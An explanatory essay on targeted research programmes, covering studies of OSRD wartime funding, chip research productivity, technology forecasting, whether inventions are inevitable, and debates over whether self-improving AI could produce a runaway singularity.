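The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) coordinated civilian research for the war, including radar, early computing, rockets and the first work on the atomic bomb. From 1940 to 1945 it signed more than 2,200 contracts worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight US patents. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) divided American invention into clusters by county and technology, and measured the share of each cluster's 1940s patents that OSRD had funded. They then compared how the clusters grew from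 1930 to 1970.

Suppose inventors in a heavily funded cluster filed 100 patents a year before the war and 290 in 1970, while those in a cluster without funding went from 100 to 200. If the first cluster would also have reached 200 without funding, the estimated effect of the funding is 290/200, or 45 per cent more patents. This is valid only if the two would have grown equally without the war. Gross and Sampat found that clusters with more and less funding had grown at similar rates until 1940. They also argue that OSRD chose its projects for their immediate military use, not their commercial promise, and note that it gave advanced rockets a lower priority because they looked like weapons for a later war.

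By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than clusters without funding. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where OSRD had concentrated its radar research, patents in communications rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell afterwards, and by 1965 had climbed again to more than ten times their pre-war level. The lasting growth came mostly from organisations that had not held wartime contracts, and from patents that did not cite wartime inventions. Gross and Sampat think the wartime work drew together firms, researchers and laboratories, which then attracted others. The effect appeared only in counties already among the top 5 per cent for invention, so funding alone did not create new centres of technology.

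The study also bears on whether concentrated programmes starve other fields. Clusters that had received only a little wartime money lost ground after the war, and Gross and Sampat suspect that some invention moved to the heavily funded ones, so part of the 40 to 50 per cent could be a transfer. To look at the whole country, they compared American patents with British and French ones. In the technologies OSRD had funded most heavily, patenting grew over 50 per cent more in the United States than abroad. But this method compares technologies within each country before comparing the countries, so the result would look the same if other American technologies had shrunk as the funded ones grew. The study is strong evidence that a concentrated programme can change the direction of invention for decades, but much weaker evidence that it increases the total amount of invention.

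Gross and Sampat's later study, *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War* (2025), covers OSRD's medical branch, a far smaller programme with about 590 contracts worth some $400 million in 2024 dollars, less than 1 per cent of a modern NIH budget. Its results during the war were mixed. When it began, nobody could make enough penicillin to treat a single patient. The programme spent heavily on trying to make the drug chemically, which looked more promising than growing the mould that produces it, but this failed. Growing the mould worked, with the help of firms such as Pfizer, which knew about fermentation from making citric acid, and by 1944 there was enough penicillin for the armed forces. In the search for malaria drugs, researchers identified and synthesised over 14,000 compounds without finding a good new drug in time, though they showed that soldiers could safely take an existing one.

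Gross and Sampat sorted 5.5 million papers by medical subject and compared subjects that had wartime contracts with those that had none. Among subjects that researchers had barely studied before the war, those with contracts grew rapidly, and in 1970 they still had 50 to 100 per cent more papers a year than before the war. The gain was larger in basic research than in clinical research. Established subjects with contracts grew during the war but had returned to their 1940 level by 1970. Drug companies also introduced more new drugs in the areas the programme had supported, typically one or two more a year in each area during the 1950s.

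Penicillin might have attracted researchers after the war anyway, so Gross and Sampat tried to rule out other explanations. The result held when they controlled for later NIH funding. The medical problems of the First World War, when there was no comparable programme, also did not lead to a similar rise in research. The second test is less convincing than the first, because doctors in 1918 had nothing like penicillin to follow up.

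This practical programme opened new subjects for basic science, apparently because people trying to make a drug kept running into unanswered questions. Critics of targeting expect such programmes to use up basic science without replacing it. But the programme also relied on existing science. Gross and Sampat note that leaders of the wartime effort stressed how much it owed to interwar science, much of which private foundations had funded. The results of five years of concentrated research are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a country kept it up for fifty years.

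### Holding a target for forty years

The computer chip industry comes closest to a test of that kind. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and chip makers have long treated it as a target as well as a forecast. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues (2020) calculated how much research it took to keep up the pace. They divided the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers to estimate how many researchers that money could employ.

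Between the early 1970s and 2014, transistor density grew steadily by about 35 per cent a year, while the number of researchers rose about eighteenfold. Each researcher therefore contributed about one eighteenth as much to the growth rate as before, and the industry had to double its research effort roughly every ten years to keep that rate constant. Some of the research money went into the long struggle to print chips with extreme ultraviolet light.

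Rising costs of this kind also occur outside targeted research. Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity in farming, medicine and the American economy as a whole, where most research is not directed toward a single goal. They measure productivity as percentage growth per researcher. This is a demanding standard, because a 35 per cent increase adds far more transistors to a modern chip than to one from 1971. The case of chips shows that an industry can keep to a target through decades of obstacles if its customers will pay more and more for the research. It is harder to see how a programme with a fixed budget could do the same.

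### When concentration works

Energy research shows that the amount of money spent does not by itself explain why programmes succeed. The Congressional Research Service calculates that, in 2008 dollars, the US government spent $118 billion on energy technology over the 35 years after the 1973 oil crisis, compared with $22 billion on the Manhattan Project and $98 billion on Apollo, although the money for those two was spent much faster. People generally regard the energy programmes of the 1970s as the least successful of the three.

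Five other conditions seem to matter more: a known principle, a measurable target, tasks that different teams can work on separately, several approaches in parallel, and components that already exist. The table applies them to the programmes above and to the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which Congress created in 1980 to support producing liquid and gas fuels from coal and oil shale.

| Programme | Known principle | Measurable target | Separable tasks | Parallel approaches | Existing components | Reached its aim |
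|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Few | Yes |
| Human Genome Project | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some | Most | Yes |
| Operation Warp Speed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with fewer doses than planned |
| War on cancer | No | Not for a cure | Partly | Yes | Few | No general cure |
| Fifth Generation | No | For speed only | Yes | No | Some | No |
| Synthetic fuels | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

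A known principle is the best single guide to whether a programme will succeed. The three successes all had one, and the war on cancer and the Fifth Generation did not. Existing components seem to save time and money, but they were not essential, since the Manhattan Project had to create most of what it needed. Parallel approaches did not help much against cancer, where researchers tried many things without knowing what they were looking for. They matter most when people understand the principle but don't know which way of applying it will work. Groves was in that position with his two materials, as were the wartime doctors who backed the wrong method of making penicillin.

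Synthetic fuels do not fit the pattern. The chemistry was well established, since Germany had run much of its war effort on fuel made from coal. Congress set targets in barrels per day, and the Synthetic Fuels Corporation could support several processes. Yet the corporation closed in 1986 after producing very little, because oil had become cheap, the environmental costs were high and the Reagan administration had no enthusiasm for it. The Congressional Research Service points out that the government was the customer for the atomic bomb and the moon landing and would take them at almost any price, whereas drivers would buy synthetic petrol only if it cost no more than ordinary petrol. A willing customer should therefore be added to the five conditions as a sixth, which the chip industry also met. Still, money spent on protection against expensive oil is not necessarily wasted if oil then becomes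 cheap.

Such a table is also much easier to fill in afterwards. In 1982 many computer scientists believed that intelligence was largely a matter of logical inference, so they would have written "yes" under the known principle for the Fifth Generation. Planners might have avoided this mistake by asking for a small working example before committing themselves to a large one. Physicists had produced a small chain reaction in Chicago by December 1942, and biologists had read the complete DNA of several viruses by 1990, but nobody in 1982 had a logic program that could hold even a simple conversation on an ordinary range of subjects. Requiring a working example would also have delayed the atomic bomb, however, because Roosevelt tentatively approved the project eleven months before the Chicago experiment.

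The evidence is also biased towards programmes that people remember. Gross and Sampat observe that calls for mission-oriented research tend to rely on a few successes, such as the Manhattan and Apollo projects. Their own studies largely avoid this problem because they start from the complete list of contracts, including the ones that led nowhere. The table covers only six famous programmes, so it can't show how often large programmes succeed. It may also make the five conditions look more reliable than they are, because a programme that met all five and still produced nothing would be easy to forget. Historians may have overlooked other cases like synthetic fuels.

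## What can be predicted about technology, and what can be steered

Anyone who funds a large programme relies on forecasts. A forecast about technology can be about how well a known technology will perform, which inventions will appear, or what their consequences will be. The planners of Japan's Fifth Generation project predicted the speed of their machines quite well but were badly wrong about what that speed would achieve. Critics who call progress unpredictable usually mean new inventions, and a famous philosophical argument supports their view.

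### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper directed the argument against *historicism*, his name for the view that history follows laws from which people can predict its course. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* takes it from the preface to Popper's book *The Poverty of Historicism*. It has two premises:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.

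Popper infers that nobody can predict the future course of history. He concludes that no theory of history can be comparable to theoretical physics, and that historicism therefore fails.

Popper's reason for the second premise, quoted in Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, is that if knowledge really grows, people cannot anticipate today what they will know only tomorrow. Someone who fully described the transistor in 1900 would have been inventing it rather than predicting it. Popper thought this limit was a matter of logic, so better forecasting methods would not remove it.

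But this argument applies only to the content of a discovery. On the eve of an election, anyone can predict that people will soon know the winner, without knowing who it will be. In 1990 biologists did not know the sequence of the human genome, but they forecast when they would have most of it and were wrong by only two years. The argument also doesn't rule out judging which fields are most likely to find an answer. It therefore supports only the weak reading of the foresight premise, under which a planner can narrow the search.

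The first premise also allows some prediction, because some developments depend very little on new ideas. Popper accepted conditional forecasts, such as those of economics, but he objected to treating a trend as a law, since a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that sustain it. How long trends in technology usually last is an empirical question.

### The cost of a known technology

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this on cost records for 53 technologies, from transistors to milk. They treat the cost of each technology as a *random walk with drift*, which changes every year by a constant percentage plus a random shock:

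y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift (negative if the technology is getting cheaper), and n is the shock, with standard deviation K. The shocks accumulate, so if a shortage raises the price this year, next year's change starts from the higher price, not from the old trend line.

The forecast for τ years ahead is y(t) + μτ. If the shocks are independent and the forecaster estimated the drift from m yearly changes, the variance of the error is

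K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term in the brackets comes from the accumulating shocks, and the second from the risk that the estimated drift is wrong.

In 2013 solar modules cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. Over the previous 33 years the drift had been −0.10, a fall of about 10 per cent a year, and K was 0.15. The median forecast for 2023 is therefore 0.82 × e^(−1), or about 30 cents. The variance is 0.15² × (10 + 100/33) ≈ 0.29, so the standard deviation is 0.54. Two standard deviations either way give a 95 per cent range of 10 to 89 cents.

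This range is too narrow, because an unusual rise or fall in one year tends to continue into the next. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by carrying over a share θ of each year's shock, which changes the variance to

K²/(1 + θ²) × [(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m) − 2θ]

With their value for θ, 0.63, the standard deviation rises to 0.73 and the range widens to between 7 cents and $1.29. On these figures, modules had about a one-in-twelve chance of being no cheaper after ten years. In late 2023 Chinese wholesale prices were below 20 cents, lower than the median forecast but within the range.

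Farmer and Lafond tested such forecasts on past data. For every possible starting date, they estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, making 6,391 forecasts in all. The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, although Farmer and Lafond had chosen θ to match the size of the errors. Beyond about 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

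The formula also shows roughly how accurately we can predict when a technology will reach a target. For solar modules, a standard deviation of 0.73 equals about seven years of ordinary progress. Transistor costs had a larger K, 0.24, but they fell much faster, with a drift of −0.50, so the same calculation gives an error of only about two years. Vinge therefore had some reason to base his dates on computer hardware, provided that the trend continued and that hardware was what mattered.

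However, the good record of trend forecasts comes from technologies that turned out to improve. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly become cheaper, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. They could make this selection because they had the complete records, but an investor in 1960 couldn't have known whether nuclear power would get cheaper. For several decades, forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

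Forecasting costs from time also doesn't show whether concentrated effort makes a technology cheaper sooner. According to Wright's law, costs fall as cumulative production rises, so a government could speed up progress by buying more. But *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts from time and forecasts from production usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. When production grows steadily, the two methods give nearly the same forecast, so their accuracy gives little reason to prefer one explanation to the other.

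### Growth in neighbouring fields

Forecasters can do better by also looking at the fields a technology draws on. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016) used citations among 1.8 million US patents to map which technologies had drawn on which others between 1975 and 1994. They then used the earlier growth of the fields each technology depended on to predict its patenting from 1995 to 2004. Their predictions explained 55 per cent of the variation in patenting levels between technologies.

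Levels are fairly easy to predict, because a technology with many patents one year usually has many the next. Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, set themselves the harder task of predicting changes. They sorted almost ten million patents into about 650 technologies and modelled the growth of each one, gᵢ, as

gᵢ = (aᵢ + β × Σ Wᵢⱼgⱼ) / (1 − βWᵢᵢ), summed over the other technologies j

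Here aᵢ is the growth in the technology's own research, Wᵢⱼ is the share of its citations that go to technology j, and β measures how strongly new knowledge depends on old. Suppose two technologies would grow by 2 and 5 per cent a year on their own, each cites the other as often as itself, and β is 0.5. Together they grow by 2.75 and 4.25 per cent, because the slower one benefits from the faster one's growth and the faster one is held back by the slower one's.

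Pichler and colleagues fitted the model to data up to 2002 and forecast patenting for each year to 2017. The model's average error was about 20 percentage points smaller than that of standard forecasts based only on each technology's own history. Its forecasts were better for 63 per cent of technologies and significantly worse for 18 per cent.

Some of the links would have surprised most planners. For five technologies, including multipurpose hand tools and emergency circuit protection, the model estimates that growth depended more on research in diagnosis and surgery than on the technology's own research. A planner who looked at the citations could have expected useful knowledge from diagnosis and surgery without knowing what it would be. The overall contribution of a distant field can therefore sometimes be foreseen, which the strong reading of the foresight premise rules out.

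But Kerr reports that advances in one part of the network often affect nearby disciplines and rarely very distant ones. Pichler and colleagues also kept their list of technologies fixed, so they left out breakthroughs that create a new category. A planner may be able to strengthen links as well as observe them. Fronzetti Colladon, Guardabascio and Venturini (2023) analysed 6.5 million patents in *A new mapping of technological interdependence* and found that in the long run a sector's connections mattered as much as its neighbours' inventiveness. The effect of stronger connections took longer to appear but lasted longer, so a programme that expects to need other fields should probably make contact with them early.

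### How old forecasts turned out

Patent counts don't show whether people can predict specific inventions. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about ground warfare in 2020. The sources included a think-tank report, a magazine article and an adventure novel. Among the predictions were robot scouts, laser-guided tank shells and swarms of armed drones. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 to 1. A forecast counted as fully true if anyone in a technologically developed country had built and tested the system, put it on sale or begun to use it.

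The forecasts scored 0.76 on average. Those about sensing, communication and computing averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti cite an earlier study that found a similar pattern in forecasts made in 1967 for 2000. About 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than half of the others.

A study by Fye and colleagues found a success rate of only 14 per cent for forecasts more than ten years ahead, but its test was much stricter. Each forecast named a year, and the event had to occur within 30 per cent of the forecast period on either side, so a 20-year forecast could be wrong by at most six years. The military forecasts only had to come true by 2020. The two studies covered different technologies, but the gap in success rates suggests that predicting whether something will exist is much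 easier than predicting when.

The score of 0.76 is also generous because Kott and Perconti excluded forecasts that were too vague to judge and did not count important technologies that nobody had forecast. A forecaster who correctly predicted three inventions and failed to mention thirty others would get a perfect score. Most of the forecasts described what a system would do without saying what it would be made of. They are good evidence that people can foresee functions decades ahead, which helps a funder who specifies a function, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone can foresee the components.

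The better record for computing may encourage people to extrapolate from it, but Alexander Chislenko warned in 1998 that people tend to focus on whichever quantity is about to peak. He said that growth in population, energy use, space travel and computer power had each excited forecasters in turn. He recalled working out with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

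Chislenko was too early about computing, since the number of transistors on a chip kept growing at its old rate for at least another 16 years. He also argued that if programmers could imitate an insect's mind, a million times more memory and speed would only produce very fast insect minds, unless they also found better design methods. Programmers did find them, and AI programs are now far more capable than any insect, but nobody could have deduced those methods from the hardware trend. Even an accurate forecast of performance can be a poor guide to its consequences, and forecasts of runaway AI depend on predicting both.

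### Is the order of inventions fixed?

Even if people could foresee inventions, they might not be able to change which ones appear. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions exist, whoever makes it, but that nobody can know it in advance. By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had found 261 cases, according to *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*.

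In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) take this much further, arguing that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium. The Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years, but both had irrigation, street grids, tax officials and standing armies. The computing power needed to train the language model GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it only two years later. They infer from such cases that AI able to replace human workers is inevitable, and that the only choice is whether to hasten it. Barnett and colleagues have an interest in this conclusion, because they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work,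 and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there.

Lists of simultaneous discoveries, like Burke's chains, leave out the cases that don't fit. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, looked for studies that also counted discoveries made only once. Those studies suggest that about 2 to 3 per cent of scientific papers are independently duplicated, and far fewer patents are. If the chance that someone else publishes an idea stays at 2 to 3 per cent a year, the chance that nobody else has published it after 20 years is between 54 and 67 per cent (0.97²⁰ and 0.98²⁰).

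Important ideas attract more researchers, so more than one team is likely to find them. In structural biology, papers whose discovery was also made independently by another team received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. Clancy supposes that an important idea might have a 10 per cent chance of being found each year. At that rate, only 12 per cent of such ideas would still be undiscovered after 20 years. He concludes that major ideas would probably be found even if their original discoverers had missed them, but that minor ones could easily be lost.

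The timing of major inventions supports him. In a count quoted by (Roughly) Daily, three-quarters of 60 major inventions made after 1900 appeared within ten years of becoming feasible. On the full list, 30 inventions came more than a century after they became feasible, and all but one of those were made before 1900. Such counts depend on someone judging in hindsight when an invention first became feasible.

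There is also evidence that the branches can diverge. When the First World War cut scientists off from colleagues on the other side, the two groups' papers became less alike each year. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole areas that American ones had barely explored. One American, Persi Diaconis, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he learned that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on such questions. Business interests can also influence the choice between designs. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* attributes the fact that electric refrigerators prevailed over gas ones to the electricity industry's influence.

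Clancy's most important point for critics of targeting is that few people work on ideas whose importance becomes clear only later, so if one researcher gives up, it may be a long time before another succeeds. Katalin Karikó's research on RNA, which repeatedly failed to win grants, may have been such an idea. An obviously promising idea, by contrast, will probably find other backers, so a funder who supports it may mostly change who develops it first.

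Barnett and colleagues consider technologies that societies have restrained. They say the United States could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil and gas were good substitutes, and that a ban on human cloning has been easy to maintain because cloning would take decades to bring any advantage. Both explanations are plausible, but if a restrained technology is not a counterexample when it has a substitute or its benefits are slow to arrive, few cases remain that could prove the theory wrong. They also accept that people can delay a technology even if they can't prevent it.

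### Hastening protection and delaying danger

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had also taken part in the 1998 exchange about the singularity, proposed *differential technological development* in 2002. It requires only that dangerous technologies can be delayed. Bostrom thinks people will eventually develop every important technology that is possible, unless progress stops altogether. But they can still influence the order, by hastening technologies that protect people and delaying those that endanger them. For example, vaccines against a dangerous virus should come before cheap equipment for making the virus.

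Spillovers are a difficulty, because research on protection may also speed up the danger. Suppose the technology growing by 2.75 per cent a year in the earlier example is protective and the one growing by 4.25 per cent is dangerous. If research on the protective technology starts to grow twice as fast, that technology's growth rises to 4.25 per cent, but the dangerous one also speeds up, to 4.75 per cent. The danger arrives sooner, although the gap between the two growth rates narrows. The gap always narrows in Pichler and colleagues' model when protective research is increased in this way, because extra research raises growth in its own field more than in any other single field.

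Real technologies may be harder to separate. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mice by making them infertile reported that adding a gene to a mousepox virus had made it deadly even to many vaccinated animals. Pest control and a possible method for making weapons came from the same experiment, and funding could not have sped up one without also speeding up the other.

The grant studies found that much of the benefit of research falls outside its target, but this harms Bostrom's plan only if it helps the dangerous technology. Since spillovers rarely reach distant fields, planners can reduce the risk by choosing protective technologies from fields far from the dangerous one. For example, better air filters would protect people from an engineered virus, and research on filters would help hardly anyone make such a virus.

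Changing the order in which two technologies arrive also achieves less if the first soon leads to the second. Bostrom has argued that superintelligent machines should come before advanced nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, because such machines could help control its dangers. But in 1998 he expected whichever came first to produce the other fairly soon. That would leave little time to prepare, unless the machines could do the preparing.

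Planners also have to predict which technologies will be protective. Even Bell Labs' lawyers could not foresee the main use of the laser. Telling a vaccine from a weapon is usually easier, but a general-purpose technology such as computing can help both attackers and defenders.

If Barnett and colleagues are right about substitutes, the most practical way to delay a dangerous technology may be to develop a safer one that does the same job. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they tightened the limits as manufacturers developed replacements. Barnett and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI that replaces workers. The obvious substitute is tools that assist people, which need a person to operate them, whereas robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present.

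## Could a few mutually improving technologies bring about a singularity?

Like Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted superintelligent machines to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, which he feared would lead to a war that could wipe out humanity. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) listed the technologies that would allow the machines to be built first. Critics of targeting have this kind of plan in mind, and few written plans of this kind are as detailed.

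### The Plan to Singularity

Yudkowsky's goal was a *seed AI*, a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself, then use its improved intelligence to redesign itself again. He worked backwards from this goal to the tools it would require. In the order he meant to build them, the main ones were:

1. **Flare**, a programming language that would store programs and data in a form other software could easily read, label and change.
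2. **Aicore**, a general framework for AI, with a separate module for each subject it had to reason about, such as cash flow or computer code. Early versions would help programmers find mistakes.
3. **A self-optimising compiler.** A compiler translates what programmers write into instructions that a machine can run. This one would use Aicore to understand any program and rewrite it to run faster, including Aicore itself.
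4. **Elisson**, the seed AI, which developers would build from the best version of Aicore.

These tools would improve one another. Flare would make Aicore easier to write, Aicore would make programming in Flare easier, and the compiler would speed up both.

The list is short because Yudkowsky was in a hurry. He estimated that, if nobody intervened, nanotechnology would arrive in about 2010, AI in 2020 and the copying of a human mind into a computer in 2040. Only a technology that was fairly close and easy to speed up with money could arrive before nanotechnology. He thought AI met both conditions and copying minds met neither, so he set a target of 2010, or preferably 2005.

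He didn't expect a small group to do all the work, though, because he thought a mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding. A non-profit institute would develop the core tools and publish the code, and companies would adopt Aicore because it made software cheaper to write. The resulting industry would supply most of the modules and improvements. He rejected venture capital partly because investors would probably insist on secrecy, which would leave him with ten paid developers instead of one paid developer and a thousand volunteers.

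The plan therefore allowed for a great many small contributions, but nearly all would come from programmers. Computer hardware was the main exception. Yudkowsky hoped the compiler would encourage chip makers to put a thousand processors on a chip, but he did not count on it because hardware takes long to develop.

His estimate of how much outside help he needed kept changing. In the 1998 email debate (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), he wrote that with a Manhattan Project and a computer as powerful as a brain, he could create a superhuman intelligence within five years, even if no other field made progress. A year later, his plan involved an entire industry. After he and others founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000, he added a note to the plan saying that a private team might be enough.

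These changes are some evidence for the foresight premise, since someone who knew which inputs a seed AI required would not have revised the list so drastically. The fact that no seed AI existed by 2010 is weaker evidence, because Yudkowsky thought that reaching the goal in time might take between $100 million and $1 billion, and the institute had far less.

### UberTool and Engelbart

In 2008 Robin Hanson asked what would make such a plan believable. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints his blog posts on the question and the long argument that followed. Hanson starts with tools that people use to improve other tools. If engineers use tool A to improve B, B to improve C and C to improve A, progress on any one of them eventually helps to improve that same tool further. He expects progress to be fastest when the loop is short and each tool helps a great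 deal in improving the next. But most such bursts of progress soon run out, and he counts no more than three in history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

UberTool is an imaginary company that has identified a promising set of these tools. It plans to spend millions of dollars improving them, keeping the important advances for its own developers, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson accepts that even a tiny chance of success might tempt an investor, and asks what would convince someone that there was any chance at all.

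The nearest real example he knew of was the work of the American engineer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at solving complex problems, including how to build better computer tools. His team used the tools it built. In 1968 it gave a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco their first look at a mouse, along with hypertext (text with links to other text), video conferencing and shared screens.

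Engelbart recognised very early that computers were unusually good for improving computer tools, and he had a skilled team working on the idea for years. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. According to Hanson, the tools don't seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving its own tools.

Hanson thinks most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate in a large community of people who build and use the tools. He doubts that travelling forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. The need for such a community is a serious problem for UberTool, because keeping its improvements secret would cut the company off from the people who could refine them. Yudkowsky's plan to publish his code avoided this problem but gave up the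 lead that UberTool was counting on.

Yudkowsky had a different explanation, which he summed up in the title of a later chapter, "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". The mouse and hypertext helped people handle documents, but did not improve the brains that had to think of the next tool. If a designer spends a tenth of the day handling documents, a tool that halves that time saves only 5 per cent of the day. A program that improved its own reasoning would speed up the main part of the work. Hanson said he was not sure he understood this idea of recursion, and he did not see why an AI would build on its past successes any more than a team of people with tools would.

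Engelbart's history fits both explanations, though the loss of his funding may explain it on its own. The two explanations lead to different predictions about a seed AI. Hanson would expect it to run short of small insights, as Engelbart did. According to Finney and colleagues, when Hanson made this point in 1998, John Clark asked what would happen if a billion small insights were necessary but the rate of discovery rose astronomically. Clark's question is still a good one, because a program that can run as a million copies might be able to act as its own large community.

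### When a loop keeps going

Suppose a set of tools raises a team's productivity by 10 points in the first round of improvement, and each later round yields k times as much as the one before. The gains are 10, 10k, 10k² and so on. If k is less than 1, their total never exceeds

10/(1 − k)

The limit is 20 points when k is 0.5 and 100 when k is 0.9. If k is exactly 1, every round adds 10 points, so the total has no limit. If k is 1.1, the total passes 11,000 points after 50 rounds. A small change in k around 1 therefore makes an enormous difference in the long run, though it would be hard to notice in the first few rounds.

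An unlimited total isn't necessarily a singularity, because the rounds may take a long time. Yudkowsky illustrated the explosive case with computers that do their own hardware research. Their speed doubles in two years, then in one year, then in six months. However many doublings follow, the total time never exceeds four years. In 1998 he said the example was meant to illustrate feedback, not to be a realistic forecast. Damien Sullivan, another participant in the debate, observed that a loop of this kind already existed, since engineers use each generation of chips to help design the next. He saw no reason for it to be explosive rather than merely exponential.

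In practice k will probably fall, because people usually make the easiest improvements first. Suppose it starts at 1.5 and falls by 0.1 every round. The gains climb from 10 points to 36 in the sixth and seventh rounds, then shrink to almost nothing, and total about 274 points. The first six rounds look like the start of an explosion, but productivity ends up less than four times as high as at the start. Yudkowsky had a similar worry about part of his own plan, a worldwide pool in which AI programs would share their discoveries. He wondered whether they might find everything interesting in the first two days.

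### Waiting for the rest of the world

Even a loop with a high k can stall if part of the work depends on something outside it. Suppose that a fifth of the time a project takes goes on outside inputs that do not speed up, and that the tools make everything else s times faster. The overall speed-up is then

1/(0.2 + 0.8/s)

If s is 10, the project goes 3.6 times faster, and if s is 100, it goes 4.8 times faster. It can never go more than five times faster, because the outside fifth still takes as long as before. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. A fivefold speed-up would still be remarkable, since it would fit fifty years of progress into ten, but it would be a one-time increase in speed, not a runaway acceleration.

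Max More, a philosopher who took part in the 1998 exchange, expected superintelligent machines to be held back in this way. He argued that even a very fast mind would have to wait for slower collaborators, and would need money, suppliers and cooperation from slow-changing organisations. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved. He therefore predicted a surge in progress but no singularity, though he accepted that millions of fast minds working together would bring impressively fast improvements. If most of an AI's collaborators are also AIs, much of the waiting disappears, although building factories and approving medicines still takes time.

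Experiments can cause delays even when no other people are involved. In his essay *Thinkism*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly attacks the idea that enough intelligence can solve any problem by thought alone. He argues that nobody can discover how cells age by reading the existing literature, because it doesn't contain the necessary facts. Researchers have to experiment on living things, and those experiments take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times more intelligent than today's would, he argues, still need a particle collider.

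Kelly quotes a scenario in which a new superhuman AI takes a few hours to work out how proteins fold, then orders some proteins by post and uses them to start building nanotechnology. Part of this happened in 2020, when Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins with great accuracy. It had learned from decades of experimental results in the public database of protein shapes, so Kelly was right that thought needs data. But once the data existed, a program could make many further experiments unnecessary.

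The objection is strongest in medicine and much weaker in mathematics, which needs no experiments. Software falls in between, because testing a program requires computing power but doesn't require waiting for cells to grow.

### Does each step get harder?

Other critics argue that k would be too low even if nothing outside the loop caused delays. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argue that the more deeply researchers understand a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further. They call this the *complexity brake*, and add that major insights don't arrive on schedule. In their view, nobody can write software as intelligent as a person without a deep scientific understanding of how the mind works, and the complexity brake slows progress toward that understanding.

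AI Impacts' summary of the argument, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, lists three possible ways to get the software: understanding the brain, copying it, or creating something equivalent from scratch. The complexity brake applies mainly to the first. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that scanning technology lets people model and simulate systems they don't understand. AI developers have since made great progress another way, by training large networks on huge amounts of data, and they still can't explain in detail how the resulting programs work. Allen and Greaves were therefore wrong about what AI requires, although the complexity brake may still slow research on ageing or cancer.

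Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, supposes in a passage quoted by the American essayist Gwern that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design one only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. The figure comes from setting the team's intelligence at 1 and assuming that twice the team's ability is enough to design a mind of intelligence √2, or about 1.4, which is 70 per cent of the AI's 2.

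But the team, with an ability of 1, has already built an AI with an intelligence of 2. If that AI can manage a task twice as hard as the team's, its successor will have an intelligence of 2 × √2, or about 2.8. The next two would reach about 3.4 and 3.7, and none would pass 4. On Naam's assumption the loop does fizzle out, but only after several useful rounds. Measured in doublings, each step is half as big as the last, so k is 0.5.

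The philosopher David Thorstad makes both kinds of objection. He points out that good ideas are getting harder to find, and argues that one component that can't improve quickly may hold back all the others. He also observes that enormous increases in computing power have often brought only steady gains in performance, for example in chess.

The evidence from chess depends on how performance is measured. Over much of their history, chess programs gained a roughly constant number of rating points each time their computing power doubled. On the usual scale, every extra 400 points multiplies the expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds.

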